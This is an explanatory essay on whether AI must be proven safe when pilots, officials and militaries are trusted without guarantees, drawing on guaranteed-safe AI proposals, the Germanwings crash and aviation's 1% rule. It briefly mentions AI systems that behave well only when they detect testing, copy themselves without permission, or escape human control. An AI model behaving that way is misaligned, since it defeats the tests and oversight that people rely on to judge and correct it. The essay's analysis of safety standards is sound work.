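# The double-standard objection: must AI be proven safe when people and institutions are not?

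## What is the double-standard objection?

The double-standard objection is the claim that it is inconsistent to hold advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to a stricter standard of evidence for safety than people and institutions. Some researchers think developers should have to show, preferably with a numerical estimate, that an AI system is very unlikely to do serious harm before society gives it dangerous work. Those who raise the objection answer that nobody can show this of a surgeon, a cabinet minister or an army, yet societies rely on all of them.

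People on both sides of this debate switch between the terms assurance, guarantee and certification, which mean different things. Assurance is any evidence and argument offered to justify confidence that a system or a person is safe enough. A guarantee is the strongest kind of assurance: a proof, or a justified numerical bound on the probability of harm, that holds under stated assumptions. Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a person, an organisation or a product meets a stated standard. An airline pilot's certificate rests on a good deal of assurance, but the examiner who signs it does not claim to have proved how that pilot will behave.

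### Opacity and the demand for guarantees

The demand starts from the way developers build modern AI. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, engineers do not write the rules a system will follow. They set up a neural network, a web of simple mathematical units with many adjustable values called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs on a large set of examples. The result is a black box, a decision-maker whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner process they do not understand. Researchers can already access the representation of every digital neuron, as Boston University's Crovella points out in ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), but they mostly cannot say what the numbers mean. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity,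 where experts cannot say how the training data produced the weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, gave an extreme example in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (May 2024). In it, 600,000 weak regularities in the data favour answering "yes" to a question, and 300,000 equally weak ones favour "no". The answer is plainly yes, but the only true explanation is the whole list of 600,000, which no one can read as a reason.

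Developers who cannot read a system's reasoning can still test its behaviour, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing is not enough for the most dangerous systems. It notes that testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Testers can miss a serious fault, and a system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. The paper compares such systems with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. It argues that developers should have to produce a quantitative safety case for any system above some threshold of risk or capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

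Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world, and includes the modeller's uncertainty. A safety specification, also mathematical, defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification, and issues a certificate that others can audit. In automated medical research, for example, the specification could cap how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would have to predict what the molecule does in a body, and the verifier would pass only molecules it could show stay under the cap. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI.

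A system can be "guaranteed" safe in this sense without being certain to be safe. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for every input, but the definition also allows a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing power grows. All of these hold only relative to the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification over n steps in the model will then meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but about 37 per cent over a million, because the risk of model error accumulates even though the proof remains valid.

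Engineers already write such world models for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal with human users or the world economy, and they suggest using machine learning to help. They also note that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Sceptics doubt that anyone will produce useful guarantees for general-purpose systems soon. If they are right, requiring such guarantees amounts in practice to a ban on those systems. The charge of a double standard is strongest in this case, because the same rule would also ban every surgeon.

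Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the paper's co-authors, puts the demand more bluntly in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). He calls the phrase "making AI safe" a trap because it suggests that the systems arrive like an alien spaceship and that researchers must then tame whatever is inside. He wants systems that are safe by construction, built from parts that engineers understand and can analyse as they would a nuclear plant. He would have developers prove in advance that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He does not ask for a proof of safety in general, since "safe" is too vague and too dependent on context for anyone to prove. Companies complain that they cannot make such statements with high confidence. Russell replies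 with a parable in which the aviation industry breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the sea, and the breeders lobby to abolish the regulator. He thinks the difficulty comes from the technology the companies chose.

Some people who fear advanced AI do not ask for proof that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the race to superhuman AI, answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* on the book's website. They think a literal proof is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof concerns a model, which may not match the world. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. One could prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a protected memory cell, yet rapid changes to the cells on either side can disturb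 it electromagnetically and alter it. They add that even if proof were possible, it would probably not be worth it: "We approve of society taking justified risks." They object to the race because they think the danger is extreme and expect disaster by default. They compare their warning to shouting that a car is heading for a cliff, rather than complaining about its faulty seatbelts.

### The argument in steps

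Put in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Societies let people do dangerous work, such as flying airliners, performing surgery or commanding armies, without a guarantee that they will do it safely.
2. Societies are right to let them.
3. AI systems do not differ from these people in any way that bears on whether a guarantee is necessary.
4. So societies should not require a guarantee of AI systems.

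Anyone who grants the premises and accepts that like cases deserve like treatment has to accept the conclusion, provided "guarantee" means the same thing throughout. If it covers any serious evidence of safety, premise 1 is clearly false, since pilots sit exams and surgeons train for years. If it keeps its strict meaning, premise 1 is plausible, but the conclusion then exempts AI developers only from providing proofs and numerical bounds. They might still have to pass tests and inspections, hold a licence and present a safety case. An objector who moves from "no guarantee" to "no special scrutiny" has therefore changed the argument.

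The strict reading also doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that disaster is likely. Passengers board an aircraft without proof that it will land safely, but they would not board if its engineers expected it to crash. Yudkowsky and Soares may be badly wrong about the odds, but showing that requires an argument about the odds, which a comparison with pilots does not provide.

Premise 3 relies on an unstated choice about what to compare AI to. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to the aircraft, and the objectors compare it to the pilot. Each comparison puts AI in a different reference class, the group of similar cases whose history people use to predict a new one, and under a different tradition of oversight. An AI system is a manufactured product that makes decisions, so neither comparison is obviously inappropriate.

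### Explanation, reliability and control

People who raise the objection often have different demands in mind. It has three versions, and an answer to one may not answer another. The explanation version concerns the demand that people be able to understand an AI's reasoning. The reliability version concerns the demand for evidence that the AI performs well enough. The control version concerns the demand for evidence that the AI has acceptable aims, or that people could stop it if it did not.

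Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known short statement of the explanation version at a United Nations summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024. After he said that his company had not solved interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside AI models, his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman* (2024), a machine-made transcript, Altman replied that "we don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level", but that people know Thompson can follow rules and can ask him to explain why he thinks something. Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024) gives the quotation in nearly the same words. Harvard Magazine (2024) had already reported that month that Altman doubted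 whether understanding every artificial neuron was even the right aim.

Altman denied that safety requires knowledge of the mechanism, and claimed that other evidence will serve, such as rule-following, self-explanation and behaviour that he called extremely well characterised. The second claim offers a form of assurance, so he was not saying that AI needs none. It also depends on a similarity between people and machines that he rejected later in the same interview, when he called AI an alien intelligence and warned against assuming that it thinks as humans do. Someone who hears a colleague explain a decision can draw on long experience of how human explanations go wrong. Premise 3 assumes that this experience carries over to an alien intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise the comparison, claiming in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that neuroscientists know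 more about AI researchers' brains than the researchers know about their AIs.

Hinton had made a similar case about doctors some years earlier. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a "2" and asks what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he says, he can write a two that lacks them. He argued that radiologists also make judgements they cannot fully explain when they read scans, and he saw no reason to hold a neural network to a higher standard. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* extends the point to other doctors, who prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works and, in intensive care, may admit a patient partly on intuition. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors have argued at length for the version of the objection that concerns explanation.

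Hinton went further in a December 2018 interview with *Wired*. According to Baeza-Yates (2021) in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, Hinton's view was that people who explain a decision are making up a story, which eight experts disputed in *Forbes*. Baeza-Yates also reports an example that Hinton posted on Twitter on 20 February 2020. A cancer patient must choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but has a 90 per cent success rate, and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent success rate. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

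Most replies on Twitter were against the machine. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thinks the AI surgeon should probably be legal, under strict regulation, but he calls the choice misleading because it leaves out a human surgeon with AI support, which he would prefer to either. He also argues that no rational patient would decide based on an average without knowing where it came from. A machine that does very well on typical patients and badly on unusual ones can still average 90 per cent, and an unusual patient might do better with the human. He would require developers to test for biased results and to warn patients when not to use the machine, as drug makers warn pregnant women or people with high blood pressure.

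Hinton's example is a strong argument against demanding explanations, but it has almost no force against demanding reliability, because the patient already knows the success rates. Somebody must have counted operations, checked outcomes and compared similar patients before anyone could write "90 per cent" with confidence. A surgeon with such a well-founded figure offers more assurance than many human surgeons can. A reliability version of the objection would need a different and less comfortable example, in which nobody knows the machine's rate and patients routinely accept human surgeons whose rates are also unknown.

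The control version of the objection is the most far-reaching. It holds that a society that lets people have power without verifying their values has no grounds for refusing to let machines have it on the same terms. Nobody has verified the values of a president, a general or a large company, and some of them have enough power to do enormous damage. Yann LeCun, Katja Grace and Robin Hanson have all drawn on comparisons with powerful human agents or with future generations.

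Hinton's own statements show how much the versions can differ. He told Thompson that he became acutely aware of an existential threat from AI at the start of 2023 and left Google that year partly to speak freely about it, though at 75 he had meant to retire anyway. He changed his mind after considering that many digital copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, at a rate no group of people can match. He concluded that machines would overtake human intelligence sooner than he had thought. PC Gamer quoted him as saying that developers should not scale the systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. In The Decoder (2023), he said that he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. He later allowed one exception, a baby and its mother, and proposed in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells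 Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that designers should build future superintelligent systems to care for people as a mother cares for her infant.

None of this contradicted what Hinton had said about doctors. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton: "It's Far Too Late" to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, he still held that writers have no idea why a word comes to mind and make up an explanation afterwards. In the 2024 interview, he also worried that the public might resist self-driving cars that have fewer accidents than human drivers. So a person can think it unfair to demand explanations of a diagnostic tool, and foolish to reject a car that is safer than the average driver, but still think that a machine cleverer than its makers should be judged differently.

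### Which standard should move?

Each premise can be denied. Someone can deny premise 1 by arguing that exams, supervision, colleagues and courts already provide some assurance about people in dangerous roles. Someone can deny premise 3 by naming a relevant difference between AI and people. One candidate is capability far beyond a human's. Another is that a single model can run as thousands of copies, which tend to fail together because they share the same weights. A new system also lacks a track record in real use. Or someone can deny premise 2, admit the inconsistency, and conclude that societies trust their generals and ministers too easily.

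This last answer exposes a gap in the bare charge of inconsistency. Suppose an airport searches every passenger but not the cabin crew. A passenger who notices this has found a real inconsistency but has not given the airport a reason to stop searching passengers, because it could search the crew as well. To choose between these options, the airport would need to know what the searches prevent and what burdens they impose. Similarly, the objection needs independent reasons for premise 2. Societies have long put up with some risks, but this is weak evidence that they were right to, because they may have had no way to reduce them. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

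"The same standard" is also ambiguous. It can mean the same procedure or the same tolerable risk, which is the probability of a given harm that a society or regulator is prepared to accept. If a hospital held Hinton's two surgeons to the same procedure, the machine would take the same written exams and perform the same supervised operations as the human trainee. If the hospital held them to the same risk, it would set one maximum failure rate, say 20 in 100 operations of a given kind, and accept any sufficient evidence that either surgeon met it. The machine, with a failure rate of 10 in 100, would pass.

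The two policies can have very different results. An exam for human doctors works because its designers know a lot about what else a person who passes it can do. A machine might pass the same exam and fail at something no human graduate would get wrong, so relying on the same exam for both would expose patients to different risks. Someone who asks for more evidence about the machine may therefore be applying the same limit on risk to both, which is not a double standard. Asking for a lower limit for the machine requires a further reason. Russell asks for a lower limit when he proposes numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe, while Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the limit to collective deliberation.

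## Are pilots, officials and militaries trusted without guarantees?

Premise 1 of the objection, that societies let people do dangerous work without a guarantee, is a factual claim, and it is much truer of some roles than others. Objectors often cite airline pilots, but pilots are a hard case for the premise because few professionals take as many examinations, and aviation doctors have even tried to estimate the probability that a pilot's health will fail in flight.

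### What an airline pilot has to show

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 of the German airline Germanwings, flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, crashed into a mountainside in the French Alps. Investigators examined both pilots' papers in detail, so BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigation bureau, gives a good picture of what an ordinary airline pilot has to hold.

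The captain, aged 34, had an air transport pilot's licence, the separate type rating required to fly the A320, and the class 1 medical certificate that professional pilots need. After joining Germanwings in 2014, he took its conversion course and passed a line check that September, then a proficiency check in January 2015. His examiners rated him above standard. He had flown 6,763 hours, though even a long clean record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than people tend to assume.

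The co-pilot was 27, had 919 flight hours and had trained at the Lufthansa group's own school. The school had tested his mental abilities, logical reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality before admitting him. Its trainees take about 750 hours of theory classes and fly about 240 hours, some of them in simulators. A trainee who fails more than two practical tests may have to explain himself to the head of selection.

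The checks continue throughout a pilot's career. Airlines regularly put their pilots through emergencies in a simulator, and a pilot of the co-pilot's age needs a new medical certificate every 12 months from a doctor trained in aviation medicine. The airline itself needs an air operator certificate, which the national authority grants after examining the company's management, training and maintenance.

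This is a great deal of assurance, but almost none of it comes with a probability, except on physical health. An examiner watches a pilot handle an engine failure in a simulator and infers that the pilot will handle the next one too, but nobody calculates how often that inference will be wrong.

### The 1% rule

Pilots sometimes have heart attacks and far more often get food poisoning. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), reports two anonymous surveys of airline pilots, from 1968 and 1988. About 30 per cent of the pilots said they had been incapacitated during a flight, mostly by stomach trouble, and about 4 per cent thought it had directly threatened the flight. Medical examinations cannot identify everyone who will fall ill, so in the early 1980s aviation doctors set a limit on the risk instead. Under the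 "1% rule", a pilot whose chance of incapacitation is above 1 per cent a year is unfit for professional flying.

The doctors set the tolerable risk at one fatal accident per ten million flying hours, a rate some countries were approaching in the last decades of the twentieth century. They allotted a tenth of that risk to human failure, and a tenth of the human share to illness. A pilot's illness should therefore cause no more than one fatal accident per billion hours.

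They then worked upwards from the individual pilot. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a 1 per cent chance of incapacitation in a year is about one in a million per hour. On a one-hour flight only the first and last three minutes count as critical, which is a tenth of the time. At any other moment the second pilot has time to take over. In the critical minutes, the doctors assumed, the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 times. Multiplying the three figures gives

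1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour,

which is exactly the target. The second pilot reduces the risk a thousandfold, so the calculation does not cover a pilot who carries passengers alone. It also assumes that the two pilots do not fall ill together, which is one reason why the ICAO chapter recommends separate meals for them.

The figure of one in 100 is partly a guess. It comes from a study, reported in 1984 by the medical director of a major British airline, in which crews in a simulator faced more than 1,300 staged incapacitations at critical moments. In about 800 of these nothing else was going wrong, and one in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash. The doctors multiplied this rate by four because crews in a simulator half expect trouble. Their caution was also statistically reasonable, because about two crashes in 800 trials is compatible with a true rate as high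 as one in 110.

*Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) reviewed each assumption for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found that flights now last about two hours rather than one, and that only 3 per cent of flight time falls in the critical period. The table compares its figures with the original ones.

| Step | Original rule | FAA review |
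|---|---|---|
| Incapacitations per million flight hours, at 1 per cent a year | 1 | 1.17 |
| Share of flight time that is critical | 10% | 3% |
| Chance that the second pilot fails to take over | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal accidents per billion flight hours | 1 | 0.35 |

With the simulator's own failure rate of one in 400, the last figure falls to about 0.09. Even with the pessimistic rate, the FAA's risk policy would allow the agency to accept pilots with a 2 per cent yearly chance of incapacitation if it monitored the risk. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas were less sure of two other assumptions, that an incapacitation at cruising height carries no risk and that the 1984 failure rate still applies. They suggested repeating the simulator study and noted that the FAA had never adopted the rule, while Canada uses a limit of 2 per cent.

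Actual incapacitations seem to be rare enough. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* cites an FAA study of US airline pilots from 1995 to 2015 that found a rate of 0.058 per 100,000 flight hours, or about one per 1.7 million hours. That is an average over all pilots, whereas the rule sets a limit for each pilot, and the old surveys suggest that many minor episodes are not officially counted.

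Where regulators apply it, the 1% rule comes close to a guarantee in the strict sense. It has the same form as the numerical bounds that Dalrymple and colleagues accept for AI, with a simple model of the flight in place of their world model. To that extent premise 1 is false. But the bound covers only the risk from illness, to which the doctors allotted a hundredth of the total. They chose how to divide the risk rather than measuring it. They allotted a tenth to human failure, while the same ICAO chapter attributes most accidents to human failure of some sort. Airlines have no comparable calculation of how many ordinary mistakes a given pilot will make.

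Evans presented the rule in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (2009), when he was head of aviation medicine at ICAO. He quoted a former British safety regulator, John Chaplin: "Flying does not have to be safe - Just safe enough." He listed more consistent decisions and less deference to eminent opinion among the rule's advantages. Its main disadvantage, he said, was that many illnesses do not lend themselves to numerical analysis, "especially psychiatry".

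### Germanwings flight 9525

The captain of the Germanwings flight left the cockpit half an hour after take-off from Barcelona. About half a minute later, the co-pilot lowered the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. For the next ten minutes he ignored air traffic controllers, the door buzzer and violent blows on the door, until the plane crashed, killing all 150 people on board.

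The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, during his training. Doctors at Lufthansa's medical centre then cleared him to fly, on a certificate that would lapse if the illness returned. Every examiner who later renewed it knew his history and saw nothing wrong. In December 2014 he began to show new symptoms. He consulted several private doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis on 10 March 2015 and recommended hospital treatment. European rules required him to stop flying and see an aviation doctor, but he flew dozens more passenger flights. His doctors did not notify the authorities, and German rules gave them no clear guidance on when public safety should override a patient's confidentiality. None of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern.

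BEA thought he probably feared losing his licence, and the finances make that plausible. Lufthansa group pilots pay about 60,000 euros towards their training, usually with a loan. If a pilot with under five years' service lost his licence, the company insurance made a one-time payment of 58,799 euros.

The 1% rule tolerates a fairly high chance of illness because a second pilot is there to take over, but a pilot locked out of the cockpit cannot do so. The investigators therefore concluded that the tolerable chance of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times lower, or 0.01 per cent a year. The rule also allows a tenfold higher chance of illness by assuming that it strikes at random, mostly at harmless moments. Because someone who intends to crash chooses the moment, removing that allowance too would lower the limit further, to about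 0.001 per cent, or one pilot in 100,000 per year.

Nobody knows how to show that a pilot meets either limit. The psychiatrists the investigators consulted generally agreed that sudden psychosis is rare and impossible to predict, and that patients who want to hide an illness often can. Most of them opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots because they thought it would ground many healthy ones for little benefit. The investigators favoured closer examination of pilots with a history of mental illness. They thought this might bring the risk within the usual limit of 1 per cent, but did not claim it would meet the limit of 0.01.

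Pilots rarely crash aircraft on purpose. Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues (2015), in *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety*, estimated that suicide accounts for about 0.3 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation, which includes private flying, and expected a lower share on commercial flights. The French investigators found 12 earlier events on public transport flights since 1980 in which a crew member had acted deliberately, might have done so, or had behaved dangerously because of a mental disorder. A second pilot could not always prevent a crash. On a Japan Airlines approach in 1982, the captain pushed the control column forward with both hands while his co-pilot tried to pull it back, and 24 people died. On a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, the co-pilot was seated in the cockpit but could not stop the captain from crashing the plane.

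The locked door was itself a safety measure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. A US advisory team judged the safety risks of stronger doors to be small compared with the danger of intruders. That judgment may have been right given what the team knew. The doors made hijacking harder but also made it easier for one pilot to lock out the other.

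### What regulators changed

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. Usually a cabin crew member would step in when a pilot stepped out. In July 2016 EASA replaced this recommendation with one that let airlines assess the risks and decide for themselves (EASA, 2016). Germany's airlines dropped the practice the following spring. According to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017), their association had concluded that it did not increase security and created other risks. EASA has since reinstated its recommendation. Regulators and airlines reached opposite conclusions about the same precaution, which suggests that neither had much data on an event this rare.

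The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018) made more lasting changes. Airlines must have pilots psychologically assessed before they start flying passengers, and must give them access to a support programme that does not punish them for using it. Member states must test crews for alcohol, and airlines must have a policy to prevent and detect drug misuse.

These measures are sensible, but they probably would not have stopped this co-pilot. He had passed psychological selection before his first depression. Germanwings pilots already had access to support programmes, and investigators found no record that he had used one. The system's weakness was that it relied on him to report his own illness.

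Stricter rules can make that weakness worse. The ICAO chapter warns that pilots who think medical standards are unjust may withhold information from their examiners, and a pilot's own account usually reveals more than the examination does. American regulators have recently moved in the other direction for this reason. In September 2026 the US Senate passed a bill, which still needed House approval, that would make the FAA change its medical certification and mental health policies (Ryan, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, 2026). KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* describes commercial pilots who conceal a condition because they could lose their licence just for seeking help.

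*Grote doorbraak voor mentale gezondheid van piloten* (2026), an article in the Dutch trade publication Up in the Sky, cites FAA committee figures showing that about a fifth of pilots and controllers who report a mental health diagnosis fail their medical assessment at first, but only about 0.1 per cent are found permanently unfit. In November 2026 the FAA cut the waiting period from 90 days to 60 for pilots who stop taking antidepressants. It hopes the more lenient rule will lead more pilots to disclose illness. An authority that certifies people has to allow for how they will react to being assessed.

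### Operators in a nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have another way to quantify human error. A probabilistic risk assessment of a power station estimates the likelihood of each sequence of events that could lead to a serious accident. Some of these events are human errors, such as an operator skipping a step or turning the wrong switch. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gave analysts a method for estimating how likely such errors are, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to use THERP within a full risk assessment.

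The analyst splits a job into small steps, gives each a basic probability of error, and adjusts these for conditions such as stress or a confusing control panel and for the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose an operator forgets to reopen a valve once in 100 times, and a colleague who checks the valve misses the mistake once in ten. The valve then stays shut once in 1,000 times, but only if the colleague really looks. If the colleague trusts the operator and just ticks the box, the valve stays shut nearly once in 100 times. The analyst therefore has to judge how much one person's errors depend on another's, which would be even harder with identical copies of one AI model.

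Such numbers are less reliable than they look. A more recent NRC method was designed partly to reduce differences between analysts' results, which implies that competent people had been getting different answers to the same question. The method takes its error probabilities from the judgement of an expert panel. For a related method, NRC staff searched the research literature for data on human error.

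The numbers are also specific to a task and its conditions. They describe how a trained operator would typically perform at a given panel, so a manager cannot use them to judge whether a particular operator is safe. They also exclude sabotage, which power stations guard against by screening staff and controlling access. Still, this practice counts against the view that regulators demand numbers only from machines. A nuclear plant's risk assessment is one of the models for the quantitative safety case that Dalrymple and colleagues want from AI developers, and it includes an estimated failure rate for each task the human operators perform.

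### Nuclear weapons and the president

The United States is unusually strict about the character of the people who handle its nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program, nobody may take up these duties until officials have checked their background and medical history and a certifying official has interviewed and approved them. Afterwards, supervisors, colleagues and military doctors must report warning signs such as heavy drinking or emotional strain, and a commander can take someone off duty at once. The duty on doctors is notable because nobody made such a report about the Germanwings co-pilot.

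The armed forces do not rely on screening alone. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. A missile crew likewise consists of two officers who must act together to launch. The rule would be unnecessary if screening could establish what a person will do.

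Neither protection applies to the president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without a second official's agreement and is not covered by the Personnel Reliability Program. Officers who receive a launch order verify that it is authentic. They should refuse a plainly illegal order, but the procedure gives them no way to judge whether the president who issued it is drunk or deluded. A drinking problem that would take a missile officer off duty does not automatically suspend a president's authority. The Constitution lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but assembling that majority takes longer than the few minutes needed for a launch.

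This gap is partly deliberate. Officers who could overrule an elected president whenever they doubted his judgement would hold the final power themselves, and armies have often misused such power. In their widely used dataset, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted more than 450 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. They included only illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a head of government.

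An objector can use this record to show that states arm people whose loyalty they have not verified. But premise 2 is that states are right to do so, and several hundred attempted coups are poor evidence for that. Most of the attempts were in Africa and Latin America, and many countries had none. Conditions in those countries, such as working courts, regular pay and governments that most people thought legitimate, probably explain this better than any difference in the soldiers themselves.

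### Vetted officials and elected ones

Similarly, an American civilian official who needs access to secrets has to obtain a security clearance. Investigators look at the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and may interview former neighbours and colleagues. A clearance is evidence of discretion and loyalty, but has little to do with competence. To judge competence, departments rely on qualifications, interviews and promotion through the ranks.

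Elected politicians largely avoid both competence tests and security vetting. A US president has to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, who has lived in the country for at least 14 years. Members of Congress can see secret material because they hold office, but their assistants need clearances. No one tests candidates on economics, epidemics or the conduct of a war, though they may have to deal with all three if elected.

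There is a serious argument against requiring presidents to pass a competence test. Whoever wrote the test would control who could become president, and voters would lose the right to choose somebody the examiners disliked. Democracies instead let people take power with little screening, then use courts, legislatures, a free press and the next election to limit what they can do with it. These limits work best against harm that builds up slowly and that a successor can undo. They offer much less protection against a decision that takes effect within minutes.

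### What trust in people rests on

When people trust a pilot, an operator or a general without proof, they rely on six kinds of support: selection, training, supervision, redundancy, sanctions and shared fate. Selection keeps out some unsuitable candidates, and training makes rare emergencies familiar. Supervision includes colleagues watching one another. The ICAO chapter, for example, advises pilots to suspect a hidden incapacitation when a crew member twice fails to respond properly to a spoken message. Redundancy means that somebody else can take over. Sanctions give people a reason to behave, though it is unclear whether they would do the same for an AI system. Shared fate means that the pilot is also on board and at risk in a crash.

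These supports can work against each other. In the Germanwings case, the sanction of losing his licence probably discouraged the co-pilot from reporting his illness, and supervision depended on that report. The cockpit door that protected the crew from intruders also kept the captain out, which removed the redundancy of a second pilot. Shared fate gives most pilots a strong reason to take care, but it did not restrain the co-pilot because he wanted to die.

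These safeguards also work better against mistakes than against bad intentions. Regulators can estimate how often a pilot will faint or an operator will forget a valve, because such events recur under similar conditions and nobody is trying to hide them. Nobody has a justified bound on the chance that a person in any of the roles described here will decide to do harm. Premise 1 of the control version of the objection is therefore true of everyone from the co-pilot to the president.

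The objection's looser claim, that people in dangerous roles are "never certified", is wrong about most of them. Pilots, reactor operators and missile crews all need certificates, and can lose them. The claim is true only near the top, where safeguards are weakest. A president takes no entrance test, needs no one else's approval to launch a nuclear war, and in a conventional war may face little of the danger that the soldiers he or she sends to fight do.

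An objector who wants AI systems treated like people therefore has to say which people. Treating them like pilots would subject developers to examinations, repeated checks, continuous monitoring and an authority that could take their product out of service. The standard for presidents is much lower, but the best reason for it is that voters have a right to choose who governs them, and that reason doesn't apply to AI systems, which no one has elected.

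## Are human minds black boxes too?

An examiner can watch how a pilot handles an engine failure, but not how the pilot decides what to do. Pilots may not reliably know this about themselves either, because psychologists have found many cases in which people sincerely give false reasons for their choices. The explanation version of the double-standard objection builds on these findings. If people cannot say what caused their decisions, it seems unfair to require this of a machine. Altman's remark about not understanding a brain neuron by neuron is a short form of the same argument.

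Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) made the case in full in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They favour transparency and think people should have some right to an explanation when an algorithm decides something about them, but they oppose demanding that developers open up a system's inner workings. They criticise, for example, a 2018 report on AI by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a full explanation of its decisions. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if those systems were less accurate.

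Zerilli and his co-authors answer with a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can explain a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons are enough to explain her decision without mentioning her neurons. A judge's reasons for a sentence are longer but of the same kind, and nobody has ever required a judge to give more. So an AI system should not have to give more either. A car insurer's algorithm could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. She would then know what counted against her and what she could change, without being told the network's weights.

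Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, had already reached a similar view in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They found that people who demand an explanation from someone typically want to know whether and how a particular factor affected the outcome. They thought AI systems could generally provide this, though sometimes only with considerable effort, and recommended holding AI to a similar standard to humans for now.

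Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if they are, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. The psychological evidence supports only the first premise.

### Stockings, faces and jam

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic source, proposed that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. No one mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when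 the researchers asked about it directly, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

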